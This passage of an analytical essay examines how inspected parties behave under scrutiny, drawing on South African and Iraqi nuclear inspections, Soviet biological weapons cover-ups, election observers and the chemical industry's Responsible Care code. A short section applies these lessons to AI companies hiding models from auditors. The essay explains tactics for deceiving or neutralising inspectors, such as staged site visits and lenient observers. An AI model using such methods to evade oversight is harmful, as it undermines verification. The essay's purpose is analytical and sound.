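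The small model of acceptance should therefore use the detection probability the actor expects, which may be far from the true one. In the first example, where the threshold was 0.2, an actor with hidden aims that expects p to be 0.1 when it is 0.6 accepts and will probably be exposed. Inspectors who keep a new method quiet therefore catch more cheats but deter fewer. This makes a clean report more informative and the decision to accept less informative. The surprise is also hard to repeat. Once North Korea understood what the samples could reveal, it withdrew its invitation to visit any site.

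### How South Africa accounted for its uranium

South Africa completed its six bombs between 1979 and 1989. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in September 1989, soon decided to dismantle them. Stumpf (1995), who ran the country's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the dismantling committee, explains that the outside threat had receded, so the bombs were unnecessary and possibly a liability. Joining the NPT also promised benefits once political reform was under way.

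Workers melted down the bombs' uranium cores, and the last of the metal went back to the corporation on the night of September 5, 1991, less than two weeks before South Africa's inspection agreement took effect. In October the government declared the uranium to the IAEA without mentioning that it had been in bombs. Stumpf points out that the treaty did not require the government to say so. The government also reportedly feared that admitting to the bombs then would bring the kind of confrontational inspections that Iraq was getting.

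For 16 months, the South African government let inspectors examine its stockpile without telling them its history. The inspectors suspected that the country had built bombs, because it had far more highly enriched uranium than its one research reactor could need. In the PNNL conversations, a former inspector recalls being grateful when de Klerk told parliament about the bombs on March 24, 1993, because otherwise the agency would have had to. The bombs really were gone, but South Africa's acceptance of inspections in 1991 did not prove that it was being fully candid.

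After de Klerk's announcement, the harder problem was showing that South Africa had not built a seventh bomb. Inspectors began by comparing how much uranium-235 had gone into enrichment with how much had come out. An enrichment plant sorts uranium atoms without creating or destroying any, so all the uranium-235 that goes in must end up in the product, the leftovers or the waste.

Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains about 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. The operator declares 4 kilograms of product that is 90% uranium-235, which accounts for 3.6 kilograms of the uranium-235. The other 996 kilograms of uranium should then contain 3.5 kilograms of uranium-235, or 0.35%. If inspectors measure only 0.30%, about half a kilogram of uranium-235 is missing, and the operator may have made more product than declared.

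South Africa's first uranium accounts, in 1992, did not balance. Part of the uranium was in thousands of waste drums on a hillside, where cobras made it difficult to take a proper random sample. Inspectors returned four times and went through the records of when the pilot plant had run. The discrepancy for the bomb-grade uranium shrank until, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), it was reasonable to conclude that the plant's output matched its input.

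The team was also able to work out how much the plant could have produced, but only because staff had broken the rules by keeping 15 years of operating records. Inspectors reworked the figures with hand calculators. The records could have been forged, so the inspectors sent samples to the FBI and agencies in other countries, which tested the ink and other features and all dated them correctly. One inspector had never doubted the records, because he thought nobody could fake the personal quirks of the people who kept them.

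Inspectors traced the bombs' enriched uranium to Armscor, the state arms company that built them, and back. They spent about four days in a vault matching the numbers on surviving parts with the log books for each bomb. By September 1993 the agency had made more than 150 inspections and had seen every place it asked to see, including some that South Africa had not listed.

The account of South Africa's program still had gaps. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the program, or how workers had taken apart the first device. Officials had destroyed most of the classified documents by the day before de Klerk's speech. The balance for a second, larger plant still showed a discrepancy, which the agency gave lower priority because the plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium. Accounts also differ on when the program turned to weapons. The IAEA dates the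 decision to pursue them to 1974, while Stumpf says the program was officially peaceful until about 1977.

Even so, the inspectors had good reason to be persuaded. To hide the uranium for one more bomb, South Africa would have had to alter the operating logs, the waste and the transfer records so that they still agreed. It would also have had to rely on staff to repeat the same story in interviews, so accepting those terms would have been reckless if it had a hidden bomb.

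Later events support the conclusion. South African History Online's *A book claims that SA's Nuclear weapons programme has continued since 1993* describes a 1995 book alleging that South Africa had built 24 devices and hidden some. Nelson Mandela, who was then president, said there was no reason to believe it. He had no obvious motive to protect the secrets of a government that had imprisoned him. In February 1995, the British government told parliament that it had no plans to ask for another investigation (Hansard, 1995).

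But South Africa had opened only its nuclear program. It had also run chemical and biological weapons programs, and no international body verified that they had ended. The nuclear check can't be repeated in full either, because the inspectors and the South Africans burned truckloads of records in the desert when the check was finished. The records proved the bombs were gone, but they were destroyed because they could have helped someone build new ones.

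### Iraq and the cheater's dilemma

After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest. The Security Council would keep economic sanctions in place until Iraq complied. Refusal could have meant permanent sanctions or another war, so Iraq's acceptance did not signal benign intent.

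Iraqi officials tried to mislead inspectors even though the inspectors had the right to go anywhere at any time. On the first nuclear inspection, in May 1991, the team found huge magnets that officials said were for physics experiments. A veteran of the wartime American bomb project then looked at photographs of another site, Tarmiya, and recognized the layout of a plant that had used magnets to enrich uranium. On the second inspection, Iraqis fired shots as inspectors pursued and photographed a truck carrying one of the magnets. By the third, in July, Iraq had written a new declaration admitting that Tarmiya was for enriching uranium.

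That summer Iraq also secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons without keeping adequate records of the destruction. Suppose it had made 1,000 chemical shells and inspectors could confirm the destruction of 700. Iraq's claim to have destroyed the other 300 might well be true, but a hidden stockpile would leave the same gap in the accounts. South Africa had closed gaps like this with old logs and numbered parts.

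Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes how, until 2003, both further admissions and continued denial by Iraq's leaders made it less likely that the sanctions would end. Admissions were supposed to build trust, but each one also proved that the previous declaration had been false and suggested that Iraq had more to disclose. The leaders also had trouble getting subordinates to carry out their wishes, and officials disagreed about what to disclose. Some of what looked like coordinated deception from outside was probably confusion.

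Iraq's credibility suffered most in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that outsiders discovered parts of the nuclear program and most of the biological program only then. Inspectors had held extraordinary legal powers for four years, but they still needed a chance defection to make these discoveries.

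Inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British bombing, and returned in November 2002. Iraq cooperated more than before, and the inspectors found no stockpiles. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and published its findings, known as the Duelfer report, in 2004. As Coe and Vaynman summarize it, the report found that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programs by 1996, but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Iraq was therefore telling the truth about its weapons while hiding an aim that outsiders would certainly have objected to.

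American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq's weapons programs were still going. Because Iraq was good at hiding things, the lack of evidence did not surprise them. By Bayes' rule, if an observer is 80% sure that a state has hidden weapons and thinks inspectors would have a 60% chance of finding them, a clean report lowers that belief to 62%. If the observer puts the chance at 10%, the same report lowers it only to 78%. An observer who believes that inspectors can hardly ever succeed will learn almost nothing from a clean report, and the inspected state can do little to change this, however well it behaves.

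### How much a state can afford to show

If Iraq later had nothing left for inspectors to find, it could have saved itself by giving them full access. Coe and Vaynman explain why it didn't with a general model of arms control based on the transparency-security trade-off. Monitoring has to reveal enough to detect cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes too easy to attack.

In the model, one state could arm in secret and another monitors it. They can make a deal in which the first stays unarmed and the second rewards it, for example by lifting sanctions. Let λ be the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, k its cost, and G the gain from success compared with the punishment for getting caught. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and also the most that the second state can offer as a reward. Leaving out a small discount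 for later payoffs, a deal can deter cheating if

[λ + p(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose. The cheater loses the reward if arming succeeds, because the new weapons become known, or if arming fails but monitoring detects the attempt. The right side is what the cheater can expect to gain by cheating.

If S = 20, G = 100, k = 2 and λ = 0.1, the deal requires a detection probability of at least one in three. If the state could arm twice as fast (λ = 0.2), the minimum would rise to seven in eight, because faster arming makes cheating more tempting and leaves less time to detect it.

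There is also a maximum workable level of monitoring, because inspectors who can see enough to catch a cheat may also learn where the state's defenses are weak. Beyond some point, the monitoring state would do better to attack than to keep its side of the deal. Suppose that point comes at p = 0.6. In the slower case, any level of monitoring between 0.33 and 0.6 works, but in the faster case no level does, so the states make no deal even though one would leave both better off. If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, there would be no maximum, and the model implies that some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

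On this reading, the minimum inspection that could have reassured the United States was more than Saddam could safely accept. Iraq had concealed its weapons programs well and still had the scientists to restart them, so only very intrusive inspection would have been enough. But the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Searching for weapons could also expose Saddam's security, because he lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programs was also in charge of protecting him.

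Coe and Vaynman draw here on a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz, which found that nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved places of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Koblentz found no evidence for the more familiar explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had them.

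Iraq's refusals were poor evidence that it had weapons at the time. Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse any inspection, and there would have been no war. That is too strong, because a government that planned to restart its programs after sanctions had a reason to avoid permanent, thorough monitoring even by perfectly discreet inspectors, and Braut-Hegghammer's dilemma gave it a reason to limit what it admitted.

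North Korea had also turned inspectors away by saying that the sites were military. Its refusal deserved more suspicion than Iraq's because laboratory results already contradicted its declaration and the agency had offered to protect its secrets. Iraq could reasonably doubt such an offer after what had happened with the CIA.

Coe and Vaynman dispute other scholars' claim that no inspection can prove a negative. They argue that enough inspectors could have watched every possible facility in Iraq, and that the Iraq Survey Group came close to doing this at modest cost. But the group worked after an invasion had removed Saddam's regime, whose safety had been the obstacle to such proof. The group's success therefore shows that Iraq could technically have proved it was hiding nothing, but not that Saddam could have survived doing so.

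An honest state may resist inspection because it would reveal military weaknesses. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspection of its forces partly because other countries would have discovered the "bareness of the cupboard". The naval treaties of the period avoided this problem because battleships took years to build and any competent spy could see them in the dockyard.

Negotiators can also design an inspection to reveal less. In the 1980s the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realized it could not accept this itself. Their 1987 treaty used narrower inspections. At a missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides judged the chance of detection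 high enough.

### What AI companies have in place of uranium

AI companies face a milder form of this trade-off. The training logs that could expose an undisclosed model also contain the methods used to build the disclosed ones, much as Saddam's security office held two kinds of secrets. But a company usually risks only losing trade secrets to a rival, so it has less excuse than Saddam had for refusing inspection.

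An AI company could do what Iraq did at Tuwaitha by submitting one model for testing and keeping others to itself. Inspectors in North Korea got around this problem with satellite images, which the government could not alter. The nearest equivalents for AI are cloud providers' invoices, electricity use and employees willing to talk.

The comparison is weakest in measurement. Nuclear inspectors agree on what to count, and physics guarantees that the uranium going into a plant equals the uranium coming out. The closest equivalent at an AI company is chip-hours, but researchers who find a better method can train a much more capable model with the same number of hours, so a complete account of the chips would still leave the danger uncertain. Inspectors can also discover that a kilogram of plutonium is missing by checking the stock, but a similar check would not detect the theft of a model's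 weights, because copying them leaves the original intact.

AI also changes faster. South Africa's pilot plant had closed in February 1990, so inspectors spent two years studying a plant that was no longer operating. A company may replace its model before auditors have finished examining it. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for anything that is small, quick to produce or hard to distinguish from permitted activity, because inspectors must look more often and in more places. A dangerous model has all three properties. The data centers used to train the largest models are easier to find, which is one reason proposals for verification between states focus on them.

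The difference between South Africa and Iraq suggests that keeping training logs is an inexpensive precaution for AI companies. South Africa could prove its case because some of its staff had kept records that they were supposed to destroy. Iraq had got rid of the proof along with the weapons. A company that deletes its training logs after a few months may, like Iraq, be unable to disprove a false accusation, such as that it trained a secret model.

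## Soviet biological weapons: declarations and site visits that hid a programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has never had inspectors. Even inspectors would have lacked the kind of evidence that exposed North Korea's plutonium, because a laboratory can destroy its stock of germs and grow a new one from a small sample. The Soviet Union signed the convention while expanding a secret biological weapons program. It later took part in the members' annual exchange of information and let British and American experts visit some of the program's institutes.

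### Joining a treaty without inspections

Britain proposed the Biological Weapons Convention, and in November 1969 the United States announced that it was giving up its biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the proposal until 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), written testimony for the US Congress, states that the British draft banned research and provided for on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. At the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme.

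Without inspections, a state that cheated had almost no chance of being caught. Signing the treaty was therefore as easy for a state that meant to cheat as for one that meant to comply, so other states couldn't tell them apart by their signatures.

Leitenberg wrote the standard history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), with Raymond Zilinskas. He testified that the program had 40 to 50 facilities. The ministries of defense, agriculture and health ran some of them, and the rest belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that most of what outsiders know comes from scientists who worked in Biopreparat. The government's documents on the offensive program remain classified, and the officers who ran it have spoken only to deny it.

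### What states report each year

In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed to exchange information every year. Such exchanges are *confidence-building measures*, in which states share information or allow observation to reduce fear of attack, without limiting their weapons. The annual forms now cover laboratories and biodefense programs, disease outbreaks, publication of research, laws, past weapons programs and vaccine plants, according to a background document by the convention's UN office in Geneva (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025).

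The Soviet Union took part in the declarations while maintaining that it had never had biological weapons. Until 1991 the forms had no question about past weapons programs, so a government could complete them without mentioning one. Other members could only ask for more information. The State Department (1989), for example, asked Moscow to clarify the role of a facility at Sverdlovsk linked to a Defense Ministry microbiology institute. Anthrax had broken out in that city in 1979, just downwind of a military site, and Soviet officials had blamed tainted meat.

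Participation has grown, with a record 113 members reporting in 2024 and 108 of the 189 by September 12, 2025. But in August 2025 the support unit's chief told a meeting that only other member governments could read 65% of the reports submitted so far that year, according to the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025). The public could therefore read about 36 of the 102 reports submitted by then, from fewer than a fifth of the members.

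Governments often don't read each other's reports either. The unit polled about 60 of the national officials who handle the convention, and 29% said they never looked at other countries' reports, 30% hardly ever did and only 7% did so regularly. A false statement in a report is therefore fairly unlikely to be noticed. The unit's chief also reminded members that the reports are no substitute for verification.

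An omission from a state's declarations doesn't prove that it has an offensive program. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) recounts how the New York Times revealed three secret American biodefense projects in September 2001, one of which involved building a mock germ factory. The United States had reportedly left the projects out of its annual reports. A mock factory looks much the same whether the work is defensive or offensive. The Defense Department said the work was defensive and therefore legal, while some experts thought it broke the convention.

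### A defector and four institutes

In late October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. British and American intelligence agencies had suspected a Soviet biological weapons programme for years. In *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002), David Kelly, a microbiologist who took part in all the later visits, says that senior policymakers took notice only after Pasechnik's account.

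Soviet officials knew what Pasechnik could reveal and chose to keep hiding it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) made public internal papers that include a Foreign Ministry proposal from January 1990 to exchange some information with the Americans. The defense minister objected that this would contradict earlier Soviet denials, and the Foreign Ministry backed down within a day. After Britain and the United States protested in May, officials drafted talking points for Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze to use with his American counterpart in August. The talking points flatly denied that the country had biological weapons and, as part of the cover-up, offered visits to any biological facility the Americans had named.

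It is less clear how much the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew at each stage. Leitenberg says Politburo documents prove that Gorbachev knew of the illegal program while denying it to Western leaders. Hoffman finds his role unclear before May 15, 1990, when a colleague sent him a very selective account of the program. Both agree that officials lied to their own leaders as well as to foreigners, so even a sincere promise of openness from a Soviet leader would have been unreliable.

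Negotiators then settled how many sites the visitors would see, how long they would stay, where they could go, and what they could record. The talks gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 a small British and American team visited four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik knew well.

At Obolensk, the hosts kept the team out of parts of the main research building, claiming quarantine rules applied. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, officials said test chambers were for agricultural projects. The visitors had too little time to investigate in detail, and the two sides argued about taking samples. The team left without conclusive proof but, Hoffman reports, more suspicious than before.

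### How Moscow used the return visits

Gorbachev had asked for nothing in return for his invitation, but by late 1990 Soviet negotiators expected visits of their own. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites. Three had contributed to the weapons program that the United States had ended in 1969, and the fourth made vaccines for the military. The team saw dilapidated bunkers, derelict filling lines and partly dismantled test chambers, and claimed that the Americans were keeping a weapons capability in reserve. Kelly calls this an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations. The United States was honest about having ended its program, but it had not paid to demolish the old buildings, so the Soviet team could cite them as evidence against it.

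In a second round of visits in early 1994, Russian officials visited two Pfizer sites, a government animal disease center and a British firm, Evans Medical. The Russians suspected Evans of making anthrax, but it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War, and it satisfied the visitors without much trouble. Pfizer, worried about its trade secrets, let the Russians in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened.

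Pfizer's experience alarmed the rest of the American drug industry. Kelly lists this reaction among the reasons the United States rejected a draft agreement on verifying the convention in 2001. Reciprocal visits thus placed a heavy burden on private companies in an open country, which helped to prevent a stronger inspection system for everyone. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the convention still had no formal verification in August 2026. Members were negotiating ways to strengthen it, but they decide by consensus, and Iran and Russia had raised objections. The next session opens on December 7.

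### The agreement of 1992 and its collapse

In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet programme had existed and promised to end it, but more defectors reported that work was continuing. That September, in a joint statement with Britain and the United States, Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time and to clarify what it had told the UN about its past programme.

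In November a Russian commission investigated the Leningrad institute with British and American observers present. The observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The commission found nothing wrong, but the observers thought the inquiry superficial.

In October 1993 and January 1994, British and American teams visited three new Russian sites and returned to Obolensk. The two sides disagreed about where a site ended. Some facilities shared their grounds with other organizations that the visitors wanted to see, but the Russians defined each site by legal ownership and let visitors go to a neighboring building only if they gave up a visit elsewhere. Even so, the teams saw signs of past weapons work at all three new sites, including hardened production buildings and more safety containment than the work then under way required.

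The military laboratories stayed closed. In April 1994 Britain and the United States gave a confidential account of their own former programs. Russia did not reciprocate, and its presentation that October fell well short of what the two governments had expected. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for the failure of the talks between 1993 and 1996. Kelly partly blames the Western governments, citing a collective lack of resolve and a last letter from the Russian foreign minister, in April 1996, that the United States never answered. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014, and senior officials under President Vladimir Putin have again claimed that the Soviet program was purely defensive.

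### Why hosting was cheap

Pasechnik's information guided the choice of institutes for the 1991 visits, so Moscow didn't control everything about them. But all four institutes belonged to the civilian side of the programme, the dates came out of long negotiation, and almost everything in the buildings had a peaceful use. Suppose a certain kind of production equipment is present at 90% of weapons sites and 60% of ordinary vaccine plants. By Bayes' rule, an inspector who puts the chance that a site makes weapons at 50% should raise that estimate only to 60% after finding the equipment.

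Refusing inspection would have hurt Moscow, because it wanted Western cooperation on much larger matters and two governments had already accused it. In the small model, a penalty R for refusing raises the threshold to (V + R − c)/L. With V = 10, R = 12, c = 4 and L = 30, the threshold is 0.6, so an actor with hidden aims accepts even if it expects inspectors to have a 50% chance of success.

Pasechnik's defection probably lowered L as well. Britain and the United States already believed him and had raised the matter quietly, so they would have learned little from a bad visit. If L falls to 15, the threshold rises to 1.2 and the actor accepts inspection regardless of what the inspectors might find.

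### Evasion as evidence

Kelly nevertheless considers the visits a significant achievement. They confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites the teams saw, partly through how the hosts behaved. This made his account of the other sites more credible. The visits also encouraged Yeltsin's admission.

How much an observer can infer from being refused access to a laboratory depends on how often honest hosts refuse it. Suppose hosts with a weapons program block access on half of all visits and honest hosts do so on a tenth. An observer who thought a program was 50% likely before the visit should be 83% sure of one after a team is turned away. If honest hosts are as protective as Pfizer was and block access on 40% of visits, the observer should be only 56% sure. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors when he had no weapons left to hide, and the US government wrongly concluded that he still had them.

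Giving a false explanation is stronger evidence of a hidden programme than refusing access. A company with trade secrets may well keep visitors out of a room, but it has much less reason to invent a use for the equipment inside, or to have managers deny what their own scientists have just said. The visitors at Koltsovo and Leningrad could recognize false explanations because they already had Pasechnik's account to compare them with.

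The inspectors could not tell from evasion alone how large the programme was or whether it was still running. To find out, they needed documents, access to the military sites or more people willing to talk. Western experts later disagreed about whether the programme was active, dormant or beyond revival.

### What insiders can add

Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat, was on the Soviet side during the early visits. He later went to the United States and confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the visitors. He had a better overview of the organization than Pasechnik. But Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about decisions at the highest level, so insiders could describe the laboratories better than the plans for using the weapons.

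An AI company's equipment is even harder to interpret than a vaccine plant's. A visitor to a data center sees the same racks of chips whether they are training a model for medical research or one for breaking into computers. Testing the model may not show what it is for either, because a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them. The staff are more likely to know what their managers asked for and who will use the model.

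The main argument for protecting whistleblowers is that it makes a hidden project more likely to be exposed. Suppose 200 employees know about a project and each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is about 18%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one report rises to about 87%, without giving outsiders access to the company's secrets. Agreements like OpenAI's old exit terms, which put critics' equity at risk, lower that chance. Pasechnik had to leave his country to speak, more than 14 years after the convention took effect.

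Insiders can also be mistaken or bear a grudge, and a public report could spread dangerous knowledge. Both are reasons to protect reports made to an authority that can keep secrets and send inspectors to check the claims, much as the 1991 visits checked Pasechnik's account.

A company could respond by telling fewer people. If only 20 employees know about the project, the yearly chance of a report falls back to 18% even with protection. But the company then has to run the project with 20 people, and keep everyone who maintains its chips from asking what the chips are for.

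## Election observers and the chemical industry's safety code: why bad performers join

Governments with something to hide have sometimes admitted inspectors, as Iraq and the Soviet Union did, but a few cases can't show how common this is. Election observation and the American chemical industry's safety code provide much larger samples. More than 150 countries have held elections and could have invited foreign observers, and about 1,500 chemical companies could have signed up to the code. Researchers can compare those that accepted scrutiny with those that didn't, and can often tell how each behaved.

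### How refusing observers became an admission

In October 1958 the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista asked the United Nations and the Organization of American States to send election observers. Both organizations refused, saying they lacked the facilities. When Iran voted without foreign observers in 2009, politicians and newspapers around the world treated their absence as evidence that the government had stolen the election.

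Hyde (2011), in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, explains the change as a signal that became a norm. From the early 1960s, and more openly from the 1980s, powerful states favored democracies when they gave out aid and other benefits. A government that was sincerely democratizing but had no reputation for it needed a way to prove its sincerity. Inviting observers worked because a government that planned to rig the vote had more to fear from them. Losing office would have been a more convincing signal, but a much less attractive one for an honest leader.

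The benefits of looking democratic grew sharply after the Cold War. Governments that planned to cheat, which Hyde calls pseudo-democrats, then began inviting observers too. Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, Slobodan Milošević of Yugoslavia and Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus all sought reputable observers. By 2006 international observers attended more than 80% of the world's elections. Long-established democracies could still do without them because nobody doubted their elections, and one-party states had little to gain from them.

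Invented numbers can show how the meaning of each choice changed. Suppose 50 governments are honest and 50 plan to cheat. At first, 20 honest governments and 2 cheats invite observers. A government that invites them has a 91% chance of being honest, and one that doesn't still has a 38% chance. Later, 48 honest governments and 40 cheats invite observers. The chance of honesty is now 55% for a government that invites them and 17% for one that doesn't. Inviting observers has become very weak evidence of honesty, while not inviting them has become strong evidence of a plan to cheat, because nearly every honest government now does so.

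When the White House publicly pressed Meta to sign a testing agreement, officials chose to impose a penalty for refusing (R in the small model). The penalty for refusing election observers grew out of what outsiders had come to expect, without anyone having to impose it. Judith Kelley, another political scientist, disagrees with this account of election monitoring and gives more credit to people who campaigned for it. Hyde replies that nearly all the evidence of campaigning dates from after monitoring had spread, and that the United Nations turned down many invitations until 1990 because it thought monitoring violated national sovereignty.

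### What observers catch, and what it costs

Many governments that invited observers received negative reports on their elections. Hyde classified a report as negative if it questioned who had won or seriously questioned the legitimacy of the process. Between 1995 and 2005, about 35% of observed elections received at least one negative report. The share that governments rigged is uncertain, because observers miss some fraud and may condemn an election that was chaotic but not rigged. If observers caught 70% of flawed elections and never condemned a sound one, half of all observed elections were flawed.

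A government that cheats isn't necessarily worse off with a bad report than with no observers. On the Polity index of democracy, which runs from −10 to 10, Hyde found that inviting observers was associated with a rise of 1.7 points and a negative report with a fall of 0.87. A government that received a negative report therefore still scored about 0.8 points higher than one that held an election without observers. On Freedom House's ratings, which run from 1 to 7, a bad report roughly canceled the gain. These are correlations, and both organizations consider observers' verdicts when they score a country, so the figures reflect a government's reputation more than its conduct.

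Reputation matters most to governments that depend on foreign support. After observers judged Haiti's 2000 elections fundamentally flawed, donors suspended aid or sent it through private organizations. Egypt and Malaysia had less to gain from looking democratic, so they could refuse observers without losing much.

Observers can also reduce a cheating candidate's vote. Before Armenia's presidential election of February 2003, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) gave its 233 observers lists of polling stations to visit. The staff who wrote the lists considered only geography, so the stations on them should have resembled the others. President Robert Kocharian, whose side committed most of the election-day fraud, averaged 54% of the vote at stations without observers and 48% at stations with them. Observers reached 748 of about 1,760 stations, so a six-point loss at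 each would have taken roughly 2.5 points off his national share. He missed an outright majority by about half a point and faced a second round.

Kocharian also did about 4 points worse in the second round at stations that observers had visited only in the first, perhaps because officials expected the observers to return. Some fraud may have moved to stations without observers, so the six-point gap may overstate how much the observers prevented. Kocharian's government had still invited observers who were likely to catch it cheating. Hyde explains that governments like this one would rather be condemned than refuse observers and become pariahs.

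### Choosing a lenient observer

A government that can't safely refuse observers can still influence which ones come. In *Casting a shadow of doubt on international election monitoring norms*, Morgenbesser lists Azerbaijan, Cambodia, Egypt, Russia and Venezuela among the countries that have hosted "shadow" observers, groups that look like professional missions but help to legitimize flawed elections. In *Zombies Ahead*, Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024) found that between 2000 and 2020 the number of low-quality groups kept growing while the number of high-quality ones leveled off. They argue that a country is more likely to host low-quality groups if it has ties to autocratic powers that promote them or belongs to an authoritarian regional organization.

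Inviting only lenient observers would look suspicious, so some governments invite strict ones too. Daxecker and Schneider's *Who Invites Whom* studied missions from 1980 to 2004 and found that leaders were more likely to have both kinds if they had a history of flawed elections or if their countries relied heavily on foreign aid. A survey experiment in Turkey, described in *Competing Verdicts*, suggests why this works. People who saw conflicting verdicts on an election viewed it more favorably and were less willing to support protests than people who saw only the criticism.

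In the small model, a friendly verdict reduces L, the loss from exposure. With V = 10, R = 6, c = 4 and L = 30, a cheat accepts strict observers if their chance of catching it is below 0.4. If praise from a second group halves L to 15, the threshold rises to 0.8. The cheat then accepts strict observers even if they have a three-in-four chance of catching it, although they are as skilled as before and still publish everything they find.

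The division between strict and lenient groups isn't always clear. E-International Relations' *Mimicking Democracy Promotion* questions the usual contrast between impartial OSCE observers and biased ones from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Well-regarded missions can be lenient too. In 2017 international observers cautiously endorsed Kenya's presidential election, and the country's Supreme Court then annulled it because it wasn't transparent and verifiable enough. The Monkey Cage's *Do international observers go easy on African elections* (2018) reports systematic evidence of a double standard.

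Some examiners are lenient because of who controls them. Political Violence at a Glance's *Not Free or Credible* argues that African regional organizations rarely condemn leaders who undermine elections gradually, because the member governments care more about stability for political elites than about democracy. West African leaders turned against Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia in 2017, but he had become erratic and had botched his attempt to rig the election.

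### Who joined Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between companies, so a careless company could ruin a careful one's reputation. In 1989 the industry's American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, created a code called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. Nash observes that such codes have emerged in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

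The code contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Members had to keep reducing waste, but they set their own targets, and a program to use less office paper could have met the requirement. Each company graded its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had expelled nobody when King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

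King and Lenox could check the members' performance because federal law had required factories to report their toxic releases since 1987, whether or not they belonged to the association. The data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

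Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members, as were companies in dirtier lines of business, larger companies and those with well-known names. King and Lenox's estimates imply that a company with a 9% chance of membership in 1990 would have had about a 12% chance if it were one standard deviation dirtier than its peers, and about a 21% chance if its line of business were one standard deviation dirtier. Companies also joined because they had a valuable reputation to protect. Members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

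### Did members improve?

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After the code began, companies outside it sped up their yearly reductions by about 11 percentage points, while members sped up theirs by only about 2. King and Lenox also found that members improved more slowly than comparable companies, but this result was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for lasting differences between companies. That test had little statistical power because few companies joined or left. The results give good reason to doubt that the code made members cleaner, but only weak evidence that it made them worse.

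Simply comparing members with non-members can mislead because companies choose whether to join. Those that find pollution hard to reduce may join to get help, and they would have improved slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. In an earlier draft, they illustrated the method with Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey may lead Dow to join, which also brings its Louisiana plant into the code. That pressure gives Dow no direct reason to change its practices in Louisiana, so any effect of membership itself should show up at plants like that one. The method assumes that cleaner technology doesn't spread easily from one plant to another.

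Membership in the chemical industry's safety code raised toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the code, based on data from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled roughly four years of progress. King and Lenox had suggested a possible reason, which is that membership protects a company from public pressure, so it may put less effort into reducing pollution.

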